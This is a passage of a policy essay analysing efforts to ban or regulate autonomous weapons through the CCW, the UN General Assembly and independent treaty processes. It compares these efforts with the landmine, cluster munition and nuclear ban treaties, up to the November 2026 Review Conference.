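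The dignity argument would still hold if the technology improved, but it is open to dispute, because someone killed by a careless human operator is no better off. It also fits imperfectly with the proposals of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. The coalition's *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2021) objects to "converting people into data" and calls for a ban on weapons whose sensors look for people. It acknowledges that vehicles may have people in them, but would not necessarily ban weapons that look for vehicles. If a machine's choice offends the dignity of a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it doesn't offend a tank crew's.

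Polling suggests that some of the public is receptive to the moral argument. In June 2013 a representative survey of 1,000 Americans found that, among those with a view, 68 per cent opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons and 32 per cent favoured it. Mines Action Canada, which publicised the survey, did not name its sponsor or say how many people had no view. It also reported that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel were opposed, but a sample of 1,000 Americans would contain very few of them.

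The 61 per cent that Williams cited matches the result of a 26-country survey that the polling company Ipsos published in January 2019. Human Rights Watch (2020) cites the survey with a link that contains the name "Human Rights Watch", which suggests that it commissioned the survey. In its headline, Ipsos says that respondents opposed the "use" of lethal autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) describes the 2019 and 2020 Ipsos results as opposition to the "development" of weapons that would "select and attack targets without human intervention". Opposing use is different from opposing development, since someone might oppose using a weapon but want their own country to develop it as a deterrent.

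Human Rights Watch (2019) told a CCW meeting that three-quarters of respondents to a November 2019 poll in ten European countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban on autonomous weapons, with equal support among men and women. Stop Killer Robots also cites a global survey in which the most common reason for opposing the weapons was that they would "cross a moral line", which supports Rosert and Sauer's advice.

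All these surveys date from 2020 or earlier, and people can express disapproval in a survey without giving anything up. What they refuse to do would be better evidence of stigma, and there is some evidence of such refusal among engineers. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian company that worked on military research, pledged in 2014 not to make autonomous weapons, and by May 2020 about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against them. Armies, however, are becoming more interested in these weapons, according to the ICRC, which lists swarms and "offensive" loitering munitions among their current interests.

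### From a ban to a ban with rules

Rosert and Sauer also advise campaigners to stop trying to ban a category of weapon and instead push for a legal requirement of human control. The coalition had already begun to shift towards this approach.

In 2013 the coalition called for a "comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. In 2016 Human Rights Watch still argued that only an absolute ban would be enough. In March 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019), speaking for the coalition, asked for a ban treaty that would also include the principle of meaningful human control, which requires a person to keep real control over each use of force. States disagree about what that control requires.

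The larger change came that November with Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), prepared by Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch. It proposed a general duty to maintain human control, prohibitions on weapons that by their nature operate without it, and rules for all other weapons that select and attack targets. The prohibitions "could also extend" to weapons that target people. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argued for that extension the same month, and the coalition had firmly adopted it by July 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) calls the combination of prohibitions and duties a "two-tier" approach, and the coalition's *About Us* now gives the aim as a treaty "to prohibit and regulate".

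The coalition against autonomous weapons began by calling for a full prohibition and then added restrictions to its demands. On landmines, states moved in the opposite direction, from restrictions to a full prohibition (ICRC, 2026). One advantage of the coalition's approach is that Article 36 can assure governments that missile defences such as Iron Dome would stay legal, because they do not target people and their operators can control where and for how long they work.

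The disadvantage of Rosert and Sauer's proposal is a weaker stigma. In its 2019 paper, the coalition expected the "absoluteness" of the prohibitions to create the stigma. A duty to use a weapon carefully doesn't have this effect, because states can still stockpile the weapon and companies can still sell it. Taken alone, the proposal solves the problem of definition by giving up much of what made the mine ban powerful. The coalition has tried to keep some of that power by calling for an absolute ban on a smaller group of weapons. A ban on weapons designed to target people resembles the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which also identifies a weapon by what it is designed to do to people.

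### One munition under two rules

Suppose an army has a loitering munition, which circles an area before attacking, as the Harpy does. An operator can either fly it by video link or leave it to attack whatever matches a stored profile.

Read literally, the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover autonomous weapons, because it defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground. But states could borrow the treaty's central idea and ban any weapon designed to be triggered by a person's presence. A human-control rule like the one the NGO Article 36 proposes would instead require operators to understand what triggers an attack, assess the place where they use the weapon, and limit the area and time in which it operates.

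| What the munition does | Landmine-type ban | Human-control rule |
|---|---|---|
| An operator steers it into a truck | Allows it | Allows it |
| An operator picks a truck, and the munition locks on and follows | Allows it | Allows it |
| It searches an empty area for ten minutes and attacks military radars | Allows it | Allows it, if the operator understands the profile |
| It searches a city for six hours and attacks vehicles | Allows it | Forbids it |
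| It searches a fenced strip for ten minutes and attacks people | Forbids it | May allow it |

A landmine-type ban, which covers weapons that target people, would not cover a weapon that spends a long time searching a city for vehicles, though this is probably the most dangerous use for civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty also leaves out anti-vehicle mines. A human-control rule may permit an attack on people in a fenced strip, since the operator knows what will trigger the weapon and has tightly limited its use. The coalition therefore wants to prohibit weapons that target people "regardless of whether they operate under meaningful human control". Both rules are needed to forbid both attacks.

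The landmine-type ban and the human-control rule also differ in what a government would have to give up. Under the landmine-type ban, a munition with a target profile for people would be illegal even in storage, and even if operators always flew it by hand. But a government could delete the profile before an inspection and reload it afterwards, or insist that it had designed the munition for vehicles, which would revive the 1997 argument over the word "primarily". The human-control rule would let the government keep the munition but would regulate each attack, so outsiders would have to find out how the operator had set the munition.

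### What remains of a pre-emptive ban

In 2021 the coalition argued that a ban on targeting people would require few changes from most armies, because weapons that targeted people without human decisions were "currently not in extensive use". The ICRC gave a broadly consistent account in October 2025, reporting that armies generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with a person supervising. Sari describes similar use in 2026, and both Sari and the ICRC expect the range of targets to widen.

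These descriptions are general, and a limited number of attacks on people in Ukraine or Sudan would not necessarily make them wrong, but they suggest that states could ban weapons that target people before most armies depend on them. It is too late for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons as a whole.

The coalition's more flexible demand has not yet made agreement easier. In the last hours of the November 2026 Review Conference, a draft mandate still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", the two parts of the approach the coalition now favours. Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by 3.30 am they were gone from the text.

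## Can a treaty be made, and hold, without the major military powers?

For the campaigners who won the mine ban, the obvious response to Russia's conduct in Geneva is to negotiate without Russia. Human Rights Watch made the fullest case for this in *An Agenda for Action*, the 2022 report that Bonnie Docherty wrote and Goose and Wareham helped edit. Other supporters of a treaty want the countries that develop autonomous weapons to take part in the negotiations, because rules that bind only countries without the weapons may change very little.

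### The case for leaving the CCW

Human Rights Watch said the CCW failed because its members had no common purpose, decided by consensus, and set no deadlines, and because some of them tried to shut out NGOs.

The meetings of 2021 and 2022 provided examples of each. In December 2021 the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, told the CCW's Review Conference that there was an "urgent need" for a binding treaty. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one, and the conference told its expert group only to keep considering proposals. In March 2022 Russia refused to accept the agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions. The argument took up two of the five days, and delegates spent the other three in informal talks. That July, Russia and India interrupted an NGO to argue that it had no right to comment on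 a draft report, but the chair let it continue. Delegates also could not agree on whether to meet for 10 or 20 days the following year.

Against this record, Human Rights Watch set three treaties that governments made after a consensus forum had failed.

| Treaty | Earlier failure | Route | Opposition at adoption | Members in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | CCW, 1996 | Led by Canada, outside the UN | No vote taken | 164 |
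| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW, 2006 | Led by Norway, outside the UN | No vote taken | 110 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2015 | UN General Assembly | One against, one abstention | 68 |

Norway announced its process on the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, after several states had refused to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway closely copied the Ottawa Process, including its entry pledge and two-thirds rule. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban by the end of 2008, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

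The nuclear ban shows more clearly how a voting rule can keep one state from blocking a treaty. In 2016, 123 states voted in the General Assembly to hold a negotiating conference, which the nuclear-armed states then boycotted. The Netherlands objected to the final text, which would have been enough to block the treaty under a consensus rule.

Human Rights Watch counts the boycott as an advantage, because nobody was there to oppose ambitious provisions. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty since, so it has not obliged any state to give up a nuclear weapon. Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports that nuclear-armed states are spending more on their arsenals. Each newer treaty also has fewer members, partly because it has had less time to gain them. The nuclear treaty, for example, was only five years old in 2022. Governments are probably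 also slower to give up weapons that they or their allies rely on.

### Objections and replies

In 2022 some governments told Human Rights Watch privately that leaving the CCW would look like bad faith, since they had spent years asking the CCW to act. Human Rights Watch replied that work could continue both there and in a new forum. It added that the CCW's members had described it in 2019 as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which did not rule out others.

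A treaty made outside the UN can still be legitimate. The mine and cluster munition treaties were both negotiated outside the UN, but the UN Secretary-General is the depositary of both. The mine treaty also had 164 members when the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had 126.

Human Rights Watch's reply about the military powers is weaker. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in Norway's process, as did two-thirds of those that had produced or used them, so an independent process can include countries with a stake in the weapons being banned. But China, Russia and the United States stayed out. In their case, Human Rights Watch relied on the argument that the treaty would stigmatise the weapon even among countries that hadn't joined.

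The United States has since made the opposite argument. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, described in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), it proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could agree and update voluntary rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it and those that did not. It also claimed that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The point about separate regimes fairly describes what happened with mines, but voluntary rules avoid the problem only because they bind no country.

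With only 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020 and no government leading them, Rosert and Sauer suggested majority voting inside the CCW as a compromise. Russia could presumably block that change as well. Even if the members adopted it, each government would still decide separately whether to join a CCW protocol. In 2022 the five existing protocols had between 96 and 119 members each. A majority could therefore outvote Russia and the United States on the text of a protocol, but could not make either join. On this point majority voting would give much the same result as leaving the CCW.

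### Three mandates in five years

From 2023, supporters of a treaty also worked through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, by 152 votes to four. A second, in 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. Neither resolution started treaty negotiations.

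In Geneva, the CCW's instructions to its experts changed slowly.

| Year | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2023 wording, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), added that the experts should not prejudge the instrument's nature. Under that mandate, the Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text", revised from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations "within the CCW". A year later, more than 70 states took that view.

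The seven governments that led the push in 2026 wanted the same forum. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they asked for 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

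On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, and it left the matter with the CCW, so the 163 states were not voting for an independent treaty.

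#### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia opened the conference on 16 November by objecting to the agenda, so the talks went ahead informally to get around its veto. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair on the last day over the exclusion of countries outside the CCW.

Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, describes how the majority then retreated. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the delegates considered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding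 elements". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. The members finally agreed to draw up an instrument without settling its legal status.

Accounts differ on how far the United States shared responsibility. Løvold treats it as Russia's partner in weakening the text, but diplomats quoted by *The Guardian* said that Russia was filibustering while the Americans wanted a statement everyone could accept. Citing Politico, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five American allies, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, among those that resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany, which had belonged to the core group on mines, preferred an unspecified "international instrument". *The Guardian* reported that China had expressed support for a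 new protocol or willingness to accept one.

The experts are to report in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, expected them to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The wording has moved somewhat since the 2021 mandate, from "possible measures" to "an instrument", but Russia and the United States can each still prevent such an instrument from becoming law.

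### What a vote would have changed

The CCW now has 128 members, any one of which can block a treaty. Under a two-thirds rule, the result would depend on what counts as support. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), put the number at about 100. If all 98 were members and voted yes, opponents would have needed 50 votes to defeat a treaty, and only 30 members would have been left.

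More than 70 states accept the existing text as a basis for negotiations, which is a stricter measure of support. Seventy yes votes would lose to 36 no votes, and the other 58 members could in theory cast that many. But Van Rooijen estimates that only about a dozen states are firm opponents, so a treaty would probably pass by this measure too.

Not all of the 130 countries in the coalition's larger count of supporters can vote in the CCW, which has fewer than 130 members. Egypt, for example, wants negotiations with a fixed end date but has never ratified the convention. If the counts of 130 and 98 are comparable, as many as 32 supporters have no vote in Geneva. They would have one in the General Assembly, where 130 votes would exceed the 123 that launched the nuclear ban negotiations.

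### Why the supporters have stayed

Rosert and Sauer's figure of 30 supporters is long out of date, but their point about leadership still holds. Six of the seven governments behind the October proposal had belonged to the core group for at least one of three earlier treaties, and Austria, Ireland and Mexico had helped lead all three. They have chosen not to start an independent process, although they know how to run one.

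One reason they stayed is that the CCW offered them two more years of official talks. Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that having no deal would be "terrible for the world". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, but they accepted one. Anyone who proposes a separate process during the new talks will face the old objection about bad faith.

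This can't be the whole explanation, because Norway went ahead in 2007 while the CCW was still discussing cluster munitions. But Norway was willing to act without the military powers, whereas today's supporters include European governments that depend on the United States for their defence and are worried about Russia. Mines and cluster munitions were also old weapons that many armies could do without. By contrast, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference.

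Campaigners have lost patience sooner than governments. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, implored states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", apparently meaning the General Assembly, in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). No government appears to have offered to host separate talks since the conference ended. Six governments had co-sponsored a forum on a treaty in New York in September, but the speakers there asked for negotiations to begin at the CCW, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

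### Mines and the countries outside the treaty

If some governments left and wrote a treaty, its effect on Russia, China and the United States would depend on stigma. The mine ban has had more than 25 years to influence states outside it in this way. Human Rights Watch credits the ban with destroying more than 55 million mines and clearing hundreds of square kilometres, but the treaty's members did most of that work. In 2022, 33 states had still not joined the mine ban.

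The United States is the best evidence that the treaty influences countries outside it. It never joined, yet it has barely used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War and did not export them for three decades. But its export moratorium began in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint. And in November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member that had promised not to acquire them.

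Russia is the clearest example of the stigma against landmines failing to restrain a country. Its forces have laid mines across Ukraine on an enormous scale since 2022. Myanmar's army has also kept using them. Landmine Monitor 2025 recorded more than 6,200 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2024, the most since 2020. The steady decline in casualties that Wareham described has therefore stopped, at least for now, mainly because of war in countries whose governments or enemies never accepted the ban.

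### The members that left

Russia's invasion of Ukraine also weakened the treaty by prompting some members to seek withdrawal. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their armed forces needed freedom to choose how to defend NATO's eastern border. Finland announced a similar decision in April.

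In June 2025, while the parliaments were still voting, the Nobel Women's Initiative published an appeal by 100 laureates in defence of the landmine treaty. All five countries still left: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the mine treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. In Oslo, the United States had sought a right to withdraw in this situation, without success.

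Defenders of the treaty can point out that the five countries that left made up about 3 per cent of its members, and that they withdrew openly and followed the treaty's legal procedure. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay.

Most members of the landmine ban treaty have no reason to expect an invasion, so their continued membership is weak evidence that the stigma against mines would survive a serious threat. Six NATO countries have a land border with Russia, and five of them have left the treaty. These governments gave the military argument more weight than the stigma, even though all five had accepted the ban and destroyed or given up their mines.

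A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty sooner, because the countries near Russia are already buying and building drones. Even so, *The Guardian* reported that Ukraine was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol in November 2026, or at least willingness to accept one. Ukraine risks little by taking that position while Russia is blocking the protocol. If it joined a treaty made elsewhere, Ukraine would have to accept limits that Russia had refused.
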